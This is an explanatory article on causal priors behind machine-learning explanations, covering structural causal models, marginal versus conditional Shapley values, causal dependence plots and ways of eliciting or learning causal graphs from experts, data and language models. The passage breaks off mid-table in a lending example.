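# Causal explanations of machine learning models and the human assumptions they rest on

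## Causal models and the two kinds of prior belief

A machine learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to past data. It takes in facts about a case, called features, and returns a prediction, such as the chance that a borrower will repay or the number of bicycles that a city will rent out tomorrow. A causal explanation identifies what made a difference to a prediction. Producing one requires assumptions about what causes what, called causal priors, and people supply most of these before any computing starts. Some causal priors are beliefs about how the world produces the features, such as that the season affects the temperature. Others are beliefs about the steps by which the model turns its input into its output.

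Interest in causal explanations comes partly from how people explain things to one another. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, start from the view that an explanation answers a why-question, and that a why-question contrasts what happened with alternatives. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam and not somebody else, or why the apple and not some other food, depending on which word is stressed. The answer also has to cite a cause. Learning that a man takes birth control pills might make someone who knows very little biology less surprised that he has not become pregnant, but the pills do not explain it, because they made no difference.

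In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) add the point from psychology that people explain an event by contrasting it with a more normal alternative. In their example, a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., predicted 6,117 rentals for October 10, 2012 and 6,241 for December 3, when the temperature was about 13 °C on both days. Thirteen degrees is cool for October and warm for December, so a person would probably explain the two predictions differently. The argument is plausible, but Heskes and colleagues did not test it on readers and called for user studies.

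### A small causal model

Season, temperature and bicycle rentals are enough to introduce the tools. A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of variables, each computed by a function of its direct causes and an unobserved noise term. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, lists four ingredients: the noise terms and other outside influences (exogenous variables), the variables that the model accounts for (endogenous variables), the functions, and a probability distribution over the outside influences. Here is an SCM with invented numbers:

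- season = 0 in winter and 1 in summer, each on half of the days
- temperature = 10 + 10 × season + u
- rentals = 1,000 + 100 × temperature + 2,000 × season + w

The noise term u represents the day's weather and is −5 or +5 degrees with equal probability. The noise term w represents everything else that affects rentals and averages zero. Both are independent of the season and of each other. Season affects rentals directly as well as through temperature, because summer also brings holidays and long evenings.

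In these equations, the right side determines the left, but not the reverse. Solving the last equation for temperature would be valid algebra, but it would wrongly suggest that rentals affect temperature. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, credits the geneticist Sewall Wright with addressing this problem in the 1920s by pairing the equations with a diagram. In this diagram, called a causal graph, an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. Here, arrows run from season to both temperature and rentals, and from temperature to rentals.

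Temperature is a mediator, a variable through which season affects rentals. Season is a confounder for temperature and rentals, a common cause that makes them vary together beyond any effect of one on the other. *Causality Learning* (Xu, Duong and colleagues, 2020) gives a medical example in which age affects both whether a patient takes a drug and whether the patient recovers.

### Observing a value and setting it

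An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside the system. For example, do(temperature = 25) replaces the function for temperature with the constant 25 and leaves the other equations unchanged. In the graph, it removes the arrow from season to temperature. Physically, this would be like putting a roof over the whole city and using a heating and cooling plant to hold the temperature at 25.

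| Temperature | Average rentals on days when people observe it | Average rentals if someone sets it all year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 °C | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| 15 °C | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| 25 °C | 5,500 | 4,500 |

In the records, every 25-degree day is a summer day, because no winter day in this model gets above 15 degrees. Rentals on those days average 1,000 + 2,500 + 2,000 = 5,500. With the plant running all year, half of the 25-degree days fall in winter, at 3,500 rentals, and half in summer, at 5,500, so the average is 4,500. The winter figure comes from the equation, because the records contain no such day. Recorded days at 25 degrees have 4,000 more rentals than recorded days at 5 degrees, but heating the city from 5 to 25 degrees would add only 2,000. The other 2,000 comes from the season.

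A counterfactual concerns one case that has already happened: what would have followed, on this very day, had some variable been different. Where questions about interventions usually look forward, as *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) points out, counterfactual questions look back. Take a winter day with 15 degrees and 2,700 rentals, and ask how many rentals there would have been had it been summer. The calculation has three steps, which Karimi calls abduction, action and prediction:

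1. Infer the noise from what happened. The day was 5 degrees warmer than the winter average, so u = +5. The equation gives 2,500 rentals for such a day and the city had 2,700, so w = +200.
2. Set season to summer.
3. Recompute with the same noise. Temperature becomes 25, and rentals become 1,000 + 2,500 + 2,000 + 200 = 5,700.

An average summer day has 5,000 rentals. The answer for this day is higher because its good weather and its 200 unexplained riders carry over into the imagined summer.

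None of these numbers follows from the records alone. Suppose an analyst draws the arrow from temperature to season instead. With suitable functions, her model generates records with the same frequencies. But in her model, heating the city to 25 degrees causes summer, so she predicts 5,500 rentals where the original model gives 4,500. People reject her graph because of what they know about the Earth's orbit, which is not in the data. Pearl states the general rule that every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observational data cannot test. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* ranks questions in three layers (observation, intervention, counterfactual) and proves a similar result, that data from one layer almost always leave the answers at higher layers undetermined.

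Data can still refute some graphs. Pearl notes that the strong claims in a graph are its missing arrows, since each one rules out an effect that an arrow would only allow. In their bicycle illustration, Heskes and colleagues use a chain from season to temperature to rentals, with no direct arrow from season to rentals. The chain implies that season and rentals are unrelated among days with the same temperature. In the invented records, 15-degree days average 2,500 rentals in winter and 4,500 in summer, which would refute the chain. The records don't refute the perverse analyst's graph, because it has no missing arrow of this kind.

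### A trained model is a causal system too

The same definitions apply to a neural network, a model made of layers of simple computing units. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes a small one as an SCM. The input X determines the first layer of internal values, or activations, H₁ = f₁(X). These determine the second layer, H₂ = f₂(H₁), which determines the output, Y = f₃(H₂). Only the choice of input is random. Setting one unit in the second layer to zero fits the definition of an intervention because it replaces that unit's function with a constant and leaves the other functions unchanged.

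*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats a network, together with a distribution of inputs, as an SCM. Its causal graph is the network's computation graph, which researchers don't have to guess because engineers wrote it down. Researchers can also repeat any experiment on the network with the same input as often as they like, and hardly any other science has both advantages.

Observing a variable and setting it can also lead to different conclusions inside a network. Suppose a trained rental model receives both season and temperature, but its prediction is 500 + 200 × temperature. (This matches the middle column of the table above at every temperature.) Someone who sees only the temperature stored in its activations can guess the season correctly on 75% of days, because 5 degrees always means winter, 25 always means summer, and 15 is equally likely to be either. The activations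 therefore carry information about the season, even though changing the season input doesn't change the prediction. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) makes this distinction for language models that reason in their internal activations, and warns against assuming that a network uses whatever can be decoded from it.

Experiments on the model cannot show how its inputs cause one another. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish the true features of an object from the numbers entered into the algorithm. The numbers cause the output however the true features are related, and this is all the causal knowledge needed to predict what happens when someone changes only the numbers. In the rental model, switching the season input from winter to summer while holding the temperature input fixed does not change the prediction.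 If an actual winter day became a summer day, the temperature would rise by 10 degrees and the prediction by 2,000. Both results are correct, but the second depends on the causal effect of season on temperature, which the model does not contain.

The model's coefficient of 200 rentals per degree is also twice the actual effect of temperature in Washington, which is 100, because the coefficient includes some of the effect of the season. An explanation that reports 200 describes the model correctly but overstates how much temperature itself affects rentals.

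### The Shapley value

Many explanations are feature attributions, which divide the difference between one prediction and a baseline into a share for each feature. The most common rule for this division is the Shapley value. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in the early 1950s to divide a group's gains among its cooperating players, and explanations use it with features as the players.

The rule starts from a value function v(S), which assigns a number to every set S of players. For a prediction, the players are the features, and v(S) is the model's average output when only the features in S are known. So v(∅) is the average prediction, which serves as the baseline, and v(N), where N is the set of all features, is the prediction itself. The rule reveals the features one at a time, in some order, and credits each with the change in v when it is revealed. This credit depends on the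 order, so the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders.

The rental model returns 500 + 200 × temperature, so on a summer day at 25 degrees it predicts 5,500 rentals. Its average prediction is 3,500, which leaves a difference of 2,000 rentals to share out. The temperature alone is enough to compute 5,500. If we know only that it is summer, we can fill in the average summer temperature of 20 degrees and get 4,500.

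| Order | Credit to season | Credit to temperature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Season first | 4,500 − 3,500 = 1,000 | 5,500 − 4,500 = 1,000 |
| Temperature first | 5,500 − 5,500 = 0 | 5,500 − 3,500 = 2,000 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 500 | 1,500 |

With n features there are n! orders, and many of them give a feature the same credit, so one can group them by the set S that comes before feature i:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

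The sum runs over all sets S that leave out i, |S| is the number of features in S, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S precede i. Four conditions, or axioms, single out this formula among all ways of dividing the total:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(N) − v(∅). Here 500 + 1,500 = 2,000.
- Linearity: if a value function is a weighted sum of two others, each player's share is the same weighted sum of its shares in those two. The shares for an average of two models are therefore the averages of the shares for each.
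- Null player: if adding player i never changes v, whatever set it joins, its share is zero.
- Symmetry: if adding i and adding j always change v by the same amount, i and j get equal shares.

The axioms that people often cite as the reason to trust Shapley values specify how to divide v, but not how to define it. In the example, season receives 500 rentals even though the model's output does not depend on the season input. This breaks no axiom, because learning that it is summer raises the expected temperature, so season is not a null player of this v. If we instead fill in the unknown temperature with the yearly average of 15 degrees, v for season alone drops to 3,500, and season gets 0 while temperature gets the whole 2,000. The model, the day and the four axioms are the same in both calculations. Heskes and colleagues propose causal Shapley values, which fill in unknown features according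 to the effect of setting the known ones. To use them, someone has to state how season affects temperature.

### Beliefs about the world and beliefs about the model's steps

For their real rental data, Heskes and colleagues stated their causal prior as an ordering of seven features: the long-term trend, then the two variables that encode the season, then the four weather variables. Season may therefore affect weather, but not the reverse. They did not specify how temperature, humidity and wind affect one another. They did have to judge whether features at the same place in the ordering vary together because of a common cause or because they influence each other, and they chose a common cause for the season variables and mutual influence for the weather variables. This prior requires much less knowledge than a full SCM, which few people who need an explanation will ever have. Karimi proves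 that a full SCM is sufficient, under assumptions that include no unmeasured confounders, to answer every standard question about data, models and decisions.

The word "prior" can mislead readers who know it from Bayesian statistics, where a prior is a starting belief that data gradually override. Pearl points out that a larger sample tends to reduce sensitivity to a prior about a statistical parameter, but does not reduce sensitivity to a causal assumption. Ten more years of rental records would therefore not bring the perverse analyst any closer to the right answer.

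Beliefs about a model's steps serve a different purpose. The computation graph of a large network is known, but it has billions of nodes, and Karimi observes that nobody can follow an explanation at that level of detail. Researchers therefore propose a simpler account of the steps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) calls this account an algorithm and represents it as a small causal model without noise. For a network that adds three numbers, one hypothesised algorithm adds the first two and then the third, and a rival adds the last two and then the first. Both give the right sum for every input, so inputs and outputs alone cannot distinguish them. But changing the intermediate sum should have different effects under the two algorithms. Researchers test this with interchange interventions, which replace part of the network's internal state with the state it had on another input.

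Here too, a person usually provides the structure. According to *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026), the researcher supplies the small causal model, or a hypothesis about where to find its variables in the network, and then either tests it or trains the network to fit it. The paper tries an alternative in which a learner receives no such model and must find regularities in what happens after interventions.

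A wrong belief about what season does to temperature can survive because nobody can set the season and run the experiment. Anyone with access to a network can set its activations, but a wrong belief about the network's steps can survive even when the experiment is run. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects cases in which methods of analysis, including causal ones, produced plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights. It attributes the failure of the causal methods to the many redundant pathways in networks. Several of these pathways may each be enough to produce the same behaviour, so incompatible explanations can fit equally well.

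## Choosing whether to explain the model or the world

The rental model doesn't use its season input, yet season received either 500 rentals of credit or none, depending on how the calculation filled in an unknown temperature. Whether a feature that the model never uses should get credit for causing one that it does use depends on the purpose of the explanation. Someone who wants to know what the software does with its inputs will give season no credit, while someone who wants to know why the forecast for a summer day is high may well give it some.

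The dispute has mostly been about two ways of filling in unknown features. Marginal Shapley values draw the unknown features from the whole data set and ignore the known ones. Conditional Shapley values draw them only from cases that match the known ones. (Many papers call the marginal kind "interventional", which invites confusion with interventions in the world.)

### The argument for marginal values

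Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal values, starting from their distinction between an object's true features and the numbers entered into the algorithm. If someone overwrites one of those numbers, the other numbers stay as they were, because no input to the algorithm affects another input. Setting the inputs in S therefore leaves the distribution of the remaining inputs R unchanged:

E[output | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

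The right side is marginal filling-in.

The smallest example has two binary features that are always equal, so (0, 0) and (1, 1) each occur half the time, and the model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. For (1, 1), the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0.5, which leaves a difference of 0.5 to divide between the two features.

| | Conditional | Marginal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected output, nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
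| Expected output, only x₁ known | 1 | 1 |
| Expected output, only x₂ known | 1 | 0.5 |
| Output, both known | 1 | 1 |
| Credit to x₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Credit to x₂ | 0.25 | 0 |

The two methods differ only in the third row. Learning that x₂ = 1 reveals that x₁ = 1 too, and the conditional method uses this information. The marginal method still draws x₁ as 0 or 1 with equal probability, so it gives x₂ no credit.

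Lundberg and Lee, who introduced the popular SHAP software in 2017, defined their values conditionally but computed marginal values as an approximation because they were easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues think marginal values were the right quantity and that attempts to improve the approximation were a mistake. They also tested each method on linear models by comparing its values with the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, and the marginal values were closer. But Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) point out in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that a marginal Shapley value for a linear model equals exactly that product. The experiments therefore can't show which quantity a reader should want.

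### Impossible cases and hidden causes

In the small example, the marginal method runs the model on (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur. This does no harm for f = x₁. The model 4x₁ − 3x₂ returns the same output as x₁ on both cases that do occur, and its conditional credits at (1, 1) are still 0.25 each. Its marginal credits there are 2 and −1.5, because they depend on how the model behaves on inputs where no data constrained it.

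Marginal filling-in also creates impossible combinations out of real data. In census records, for example, it can pair the marital status "never married" with the relationship "husband", as *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) points out. A follow-up paper, *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020), tested how this affects explanations. It used generated data with twenty features, in which 1% of cases were outliers whose first five features broke a correlation present in the rest, and a detector trained to classify every case correctly. A good explanation of an outlier should give those five features the most credit. Marginal values failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional values failed far less often.

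In another experiment, this one bearing on discrimination, they trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earns over $50,000, then fine-tuned a copy to depend less on the sex input. The two networks made identical predictions on 98.5% of the data. Sex had a marginal Shapley value of zero in the altered network, but its conditional values were similar in both. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes a more extreme case from earlier work, in which researchers took models that relied only on sensitive features such as race and changed the models' behaviour outside the data. The resulting Shapley values gave those features no credit.

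A defender of marginal values can reply that zero is correct for the altered census network, since changing the entry for sex doesn't affect its output. That seems right as a description of the software. But the zero would mislead an auditor who took it to mean that the network treats men and women alike, because the alteration hardly changed the network's predictions.

Heskes and colleagues instead object that marginal values capture only direct effects. A genetic marker that acts entirely through other measured features therefore gets no credit, however strong its influence. Similarly, if a bicycle model uses only temperature, its marginal explanation is the same for a 13-degree day in autumn as for one in winter.

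Conditional values don't fix this, because they respond to correlation whatever its source. In the small example, x₂ gets 0.25 whether it causes x₁, x₁ causes it, or something else causes both, although setting x₂ would change x₁ only if x₂ were the cause. Chen and colleagues show the same thing with a linear model trained on health survey data to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, but when they included it in the explanation, conditional values gave it credit and reduced the credit of the other features. Crediting an unused feature only when it causes a used one requires someone to supply the causal direction, as they must for causal Shapley values.

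Researchers still disagree about whether to use marginal or conditional values. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, develops confidence intervals for conditional importance but calls the choice "not a settled matter" because the two estimate different things. Marginal values dominate in practice. According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), the most widely used open-source packages compute them, and researchers favour them partly for their causal interpretation. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for conditional values, instead attributes the popularity of marginal values to simpler computation and easy-to-use tools, and warns that they mislead when features depend strongly on one another. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) asks authors to state which version they compute,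 which would at least let readers see what question an attribution answers.

### The lending experiment

Chen and colleagues argue that neither marginal nor conditional Shapley values are right in general, because an explanation can aim to be true to the model or true to the data. To illustrate the first aim, they trained a logistic regression on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict whether a borrower would default. They ranked the features for each applicant by each kind of Shapley value. They then set the top-ranked features to their average values one after another, up to ten features, and recorded the change in the predicted log odds of default, which should fall faster with a better explanation.

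Following the marginal ranking lowered it much faster, because the conditional values had spread credit to correlated features that the model barely used, and changing those features did little.

This result was nearly guaranteed because logistic regression is linear in the log odds, so a feature's marginal value is exactly how much the log odds fall when that feature moves to its average. The experiment clearly shows what marginal values measure, but it is weaker evidence that they would help a real applicant, because it changed numbers in a file while holding all the others fixed. The features included age, which no applicant can change, and closing a bank account or earning more may also change several other entries on the form.

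### One model, two curves

The same choice arises for plots of a model's output against one input. The standard version, a partial dependence plot, varies that input, holds the others at their recorded values and averages the predictions. *Causal Dependence Plots* (Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, 2023) adds a causal model of how the other inputs respond when that one changes. A total dependence plot includes these responses. Loftus and colleagues prove that a direct dependence plot, which holds the other inputs fixed, is identical to the partial dependence plot.

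Their example concerns parental income P, school funding F and graduates' starting salary S, in arbitrary units:

- F = 2P³ + noise
- S = F − P² + noise

Suppose a model has learned the salary equation exactly and predicts F − P², where F is school funding and P is parental income. If parental income rises from 0.5 to 1 and funding stays fixed, the predicted salary falls by 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If funding responds to the change in income, it rises from 0.25 to 2, which adds 1.75, so the predicted salary rises by 1. A partial dependence plot holds funding fixed and shows only the fall, so a policymaker who read only that plot could conclude that richer parents lower their children's predicted salaries.

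The total curve depends on the assumption that income affects funding. Without that assumption, it coincides with the direct curve. Loftus and colleagues suggest plotting the range of curves that competing assumptions produce when nobody is sure which assumption is right.

Neither curve necessarily matches the world, even when the causal model of the inputs is correct. Loftus and colleagues also fitted a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to data from these equations. The forest's direct curve for parental income rose where the true direct effect falls.

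### When an effect on the output is an effect in the world

Ice cream sales help to predict drownings, so raising the sales figure in a model can raise the predicted number of deaths, though banning ice cream would save nobody. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, use this familiar example to ask when such a reading is safe. Their measure is the average change in the prediction when a feature goes from 0 to 1 and all others stay fixed. They prove that it is non-zero exactly for the direct causes of the outcome, provided that:

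- the independencies in the data are exactly those that the true causal graph implies
- the model reproduces the probability of the outcome given the features precisely
- no relevant variable is unobserved
- no feature is an effect of the outcome.

People have to vouch for most of the conditions on this list, but they don't need to know how the features cause one another. The rental model fails the second condition because it makes the same prediction for every 15-degree day, even though summer days at that temperature average 2,000 more rentals than winter ones. We therefore can't use the model's season effect of zero to infer whether season affects rentals, which it does in the invented city.

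Some hidden causes are tolerable. If one of the features causes the hidden variable or results from it, that feature can stand in for it, though this produces some false alarms. A hidden direct cause with no such stand-in rules out the causal reading. In simulations on random graphs, agreement between non-zero effects and true direct causes was close to 100% when nothing was hidden, and between 69% and 74% when six causes with no stand-in were hidden. The printed formula for agreement can never give less than 100%, so it presumably contains a misprint. If the score is really the share of true causes found, it does not count false alarms.

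Even when every condition holds, the measure identifies only direct causes. For total effects, Loftus and colleagues cite Zhao and Hastie's result that a partial dependence plot shows a feature's total effect in the world under three conditions. The model must fit the world well, the other inputs must account for all confounding, and none of those inputs can be an effect of the feature. The salary example fails the third condition because school funding is an effect of parental income.

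### Choosing by purpose

For debugging, marginal values and direct effects are the natural choice, because an engineer wants to know which inputs the model responds to. Odd behaviour on impossible inputs may also be worth finding, as long as nobody mistakes it for behaviour on real cases. Cheng and colleagues illustrate direct effects with two models of car insurance costs, both 98.6% accurate. In the logistic regression, the six inputs with the largest effects all encoded true direct causes, such as damage to the car. In the random forest, only the top three did, which would be a reason to prefer the regression.

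An audit for discrimination shouldn't stop at a marginal value of zero, as the altered census network shows. The auditor also has to decide which routes from a sensitive feature to the decision are acceptable, which is a moral judgement that can't be calculated. In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye and colleagues simulated two sets of college admissions in which women applied more often to the more competitive department, a route they treated as fair. In the unfair set, men also received more referrals, which the data did not record. The admission rates were nearly the same, at 62% of men and 38% of women without the referrals and 64% and 36% with them. Ordinary Shapley values could not distinguish the two sets. Crediting gender only with what it added once the department was known gave it approximately zero credit in the fair set and a clear share in the unfair one.

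Advice to a person should be based on the total effect of an action on the decision, including effects through anything else the action changes. Marginal values are adequate only if the person can change one feature without changing the others.

Explanations are hardest to use for learning about the world, because the model has to be right as well as the explanation. Chen and colleagues took gene activity measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response driven by 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values did, because they also assigned importance to the dropped genes. But marginal values did about as well on an elastic net, a linear model that spreads weight across correlated genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds,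 while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. Both approaches can assign importance to a gene that merely varies with a causal one, so a high rank is a reason to test the gene in a laboratory.

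## Writing human beliefs down as a causal graph

Anyone who wants total effects has to tell the software which features affect which. How much they need to know depends on what they want to compute.

| Prior | What the person must know | What a method can then compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One known ancestor | One feature that affects others, directly or through intermediate steps | Shapley values that always reveal this feature first |
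| Partial ordering | Which groups of features come causally before which others | Shapley values that reveal earlier groups first |
| Chain graph | The ordering, and whether the features in each group share a hidden cause or affect one another | The average prediction after someone sets any of the features, if no hidden cause links different groups |
| Full graph | Every direct cause and every hidden common cause | The same averages, except where hidden causes put them out of reach |
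| Full SCM | The graph, every function and the distribution of the noise | Counterfactuals about a single case as well |

For their census model, Frye and colleagues used a partial ordering that placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, which include marital status and education. They did not have to decide whether education affects marital status or the reverse. Only one in 495 of the possible orders of the twelve features is consistent with this partial ordering.

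An ordering does not specify how setting one feature affects the others in its group. Obesity and sleep apnea, for instance, tend to occur together. If the only reason is a shared genetic predisposition, changing a person's weight would not change the apnea, but if each condition worsens the other, it would. Heskes and colleagues, who give this example, therefore ask the user to mark each group as confounded or mutually interacting. The ordering and the marks together form a chain graph.

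### The chain graph for bicycle rentals

They ordered the rental features as trend, then season, then weather. Trend is the number of days since January 2011, season consists of two numbers, cosyear and sinyear, and weather consists of temperature, "feeling" temperature, wind speed and humidity. They marked the season features as confounded and the weather features as mutually interacting.

Arrows run from each group to every later one, so trend may affect weather directly as well as through season:

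P(all features) = P(trend) × P(season | trend) × P(weather | trend, season)

Suppose the method sets the temperature to 13 °C. Trend and season keep their usual distribution, because weather does not affect them. The other weather features respond, because of the mark on their group:

P(trend) × P(season | trend) × P(feeling temperature, wind, humidity | trend, season, temperature = 13)

If the user had marked the weather group as confounded, "temperature = 13" would disappear from the last factor, and setting the temperature would have no effect on how warm the day feels.

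The season group is marked as having a common cause, which is a reasonable description because both season numbers come from the date. But nobody can change one number without changing the date, and therefore the other number. On January 1, cosyear is −1 and sinyear has to be 0. Because of the mark, when the method sets cosyear to −1, it still draws sinyear as though cosyear were unknown, and most of the resulting pairs don't match any day of the year.

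In the *shapr* software, the user enters the groups as a list and marks each one as confounded or not. If all the features are in a single group, marking it as confounded gives marginal Shapley values, and marking it as not confounded gives conditional values. The dispute between marginal and conditional values can therefore be read as a choice between two extreme priors about the world, though Janzing and colleagues would object that their argument concerns only the inputs to the algorithm.

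A full graph replaces the groups with individual arrows. Heskes and colleagues note that even with a correct graph, some effects cannot be calculated from observational data, no matter how much there is. But *DoWhy* (2021), a paper on software for causal analysis, points out that someone interested in the effect of one feature on one outcome may need only part of the graph.

### Asking people

People who know the subject are the obvious source for a causal graph. *Reflection on modern methods* describes a four-phase procedure for health research. Experts brainstorm a first graph, refine it around one outcome, comment on graphs that the research team drew from the literature, and help combine the proposals. *Building causal models in pain research* adapts this procedure to draw separate graphs from published studies, researchers and people with chronic pain, and then merge them.

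Published graphs seldom show signs of this much care. *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals* examined 72 graphs and found that 70% had no stated reasons for their arrows. Researchers reported involving experts for only 15% of the graphs. In 54% of cases, the researchers adjusted for different variables than their own graph called for.

Even with a good procedure, it is hard to turn a person's beliefs into a causal graph. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026), a review, describes a study in which people explained in full sentences why inflation had risen, and two research assistants turned each answer into a graph. If one assistant drew a particular link, there was a 77% chance that the other did too. They produced identical graphs for 51% of the answers. If one assistant's graph contained an indirect effect, there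 was only a 21% chance that the other's contained the same one. Some of this disagreement may be the assistants' fault, but disagreement about indirect effects matters because total effects depend on them.

Asking people to draw the graph themselves may not help. In another experiment from the review, participants spent 100 rounds with a system of three yes-or-no variables. They then estimated the probabilities that would follow each possible intervention, and also drew a graph. The estimates predicted their choices well, but the drawings predicted neither the choices nor the estimates, possibly because people don't realise that leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one. Asking for the probabilities looks safer for a handful of features, but the number of questions soon becomes unmanageable as features are added.

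The accuracy of people's causal beliefs also depends on how they formed them. Participants who could intervene on a three-variable system picked the right graph from two options 87% of the time. In a different experiment, participants who only watched a system for 50 trials did no better than chance when picking from five options. A loan officer has mostly learned by watching, like the participants in the second experiment. According to the review, people learn causal structure better when they know which events came first or have strong prior knowledge of the field.

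Experts also disagree with one another. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph of Alzheimer's disease that keeps every arrow on which at least two of five experts agreed, so it can include arrows that the other three left out. *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2026) suggests asking many experts about pairs of variables and looking for the graph that best fits all their answers.

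### Learning the graph from data

Causal discovery algorithms try to infer the graph from the records instead. The PC algorithm, a standard one, starts with a line between every pair of variables. It removes the line between X and Y if it finds a set of other variables that makes X and Y independent, meaning that once those variables are known, X carries no further information about Y. It then works out the direction of as many of the remaining lines as it can.

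Usually it can't work out all of them, because reversing an arrow can leave the records unchanged, as it did for the perverse analyst. With three or more variables, the direction of some arrows does affect the records. The review's example is a university that admits students for ability or for their parents' donations. Ability and parental wealth may be unrelated in the population, but they become related among admitted students, because a student with poor parents probably got in on ability. A variable like admission, with arrows from two variables that have no arrow between them, is called a v-collider.

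Verma and Pearl proved in 1990 that two graphs imply the same independences exactly when they have the same lines, ignoring arrowheads, and the same v-colliders. Methods that use only independences to find a graph can therefore only narrow the options to a class of graphs that share these features. In the invented bicycle city, season, temperature and rentals are all connected to each other, so there are no v-colliders. All six ways of directing the arrows without a cycle, including the perverse analyst's, are therefore in the same class.

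Further assumptions can narrow the class. The LiNGAM algorithms, for example, assume that every effect is linear and that the noise does not follow a bell curve. They did best overall among the purely statistical methods that Srivastava and colleagues tested, even though the generated data violated at least one of these assumptions. Their graphs were still not very accurate. The team scored each graph by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the graph contains most of the true arrows and few false ones. The better LiNGAM variant scored 0.55 on the Alzheimer's graph. On a 63-variable graph of COVID-19 complications, no method of any kind scored above 0.07.

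(The variables need not be columns in a table: Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser have applied causal discovery to interpretable features of images.)

### Combining data with answers

Data often give the least information about the direction of an arrow, which people may know, so it makes sense to use both. Chowdhury, Rashid and Terejanu (2023), in *Evaluation of Induced Expert Knowledge in Causal Structure Learning*, ran a discovery algorithm on data from 160 random graphs and corrected its mistakes one at a time. Specifying a true arrow reduced the errors per variable by 0.071 on average, compared with 0.032 for specifying that an arrow was absent, but specifying absences reduced the share of false arrows more. Neither kind of correction fixed more of the algorithm's other mistakes than expected, so a few expert answers can't be counted on to repair the whole graph.

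In simulations for *Incorporating Expert Knowledge into Bayesian Causal Discovery* (2025), an expert who was right 90% of the time improved the graph more when the algorithm picked the most informative questions than when it picked questions at random. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) applies a similar idea to a biological data set with 11 variables and reports that 40 questions made the algorithm far more certain about the arrows. The paper calls 40 a small number of questions, but 11 variables form only 55 pairs.

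All three studies simulated the expert. Chowdhury and colleagues assumed that every answer was correct. The other two allowed for errors, but not for shared misconceptions that might lead experts across a profession to draw the same wrong arrow.

### Asking a language model

Language models can answer the same questions at little cost. Early results looked excellent, partly because the models had seen the answers. Srivastava and colleagues found that a method using models from the GPT-4 era scored 0.93 on Asia, an old benchmark graph about lung disease, but 0.54 on the newer Alzheimer's graph. When they gave a model each graph's name and list of variables and asked it to fill in the arrows, it reproduced Asia perfectly and scored zero on Alzheimer's. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) reports that gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, listed almost the whole Asia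 graph when given only its name. The model showed little or no recall of four other networks.

Two studies from August 2026 examined the kinds of mistakes the models make. *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026) compares language models with algorithms that learn from data. The language models found fewer of the true arrows (60%, against 80% for the algorithms) but got the direction right for more of those they found (96%, against 77%). Of the language models' false arrows, 31% ran from a cause to something it affects only indirectly, 30% joined variables with a common cause, and 7% were true arrows reversed. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), which covers 12 open-weight models on six graphs, reports that the models drew too many arrows and were often very confident about false ones. Indirect causes were a common source of error in this study too, but so were reversed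 arrows, so the 96% may not carry over to other models and subjects.

People also mistake indirect causes for direct ones. In experiments that the review describes, participants who had seen a chain from X to Y to Z often added an arrow from X straight to Z. This extra arrow doesn't make a partial ordering wrong, because an indirect cause still comes before its effect. But an arrow between two effects of a common cause can, since it may put one before the other when neither affects the other. This suggests asking a language model for an ordering rather than a full graph, and having a person look for common causes.

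Combining language models with data also works fairly well. Srivastava and colleagues started the PC algorithm from a language model's graph, which raised the Alzheimer's score from 0.54 for the language model alone to 0.67. But the combined method keeps every line the language model proposed, even when the data show that the two variables are independent, so false arrows can survive. On records of Swedish bus delays, adding a list of arrows that experts had ruled out increased the share of correct arrows from 64% to 70%. Guessing which arrows to rule out from those the language model had left out generally made the results worse on two other graphs.

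### Testing the graph

Wherever a graph comes from, the next step is to list the independences it implies, test each of them on data, and revise the graph where a test fails. Suppose a bank wants to explain a lending model whose features include whether applicants have a secure job, a high income and high savings. An analyst believes that the job affects income and income affects savings, with no direct arrow from job to savings. Here are invented records for 800 applicants:

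| Share with high savings | Secure job | Insecure job |
| --- | --- | --- |
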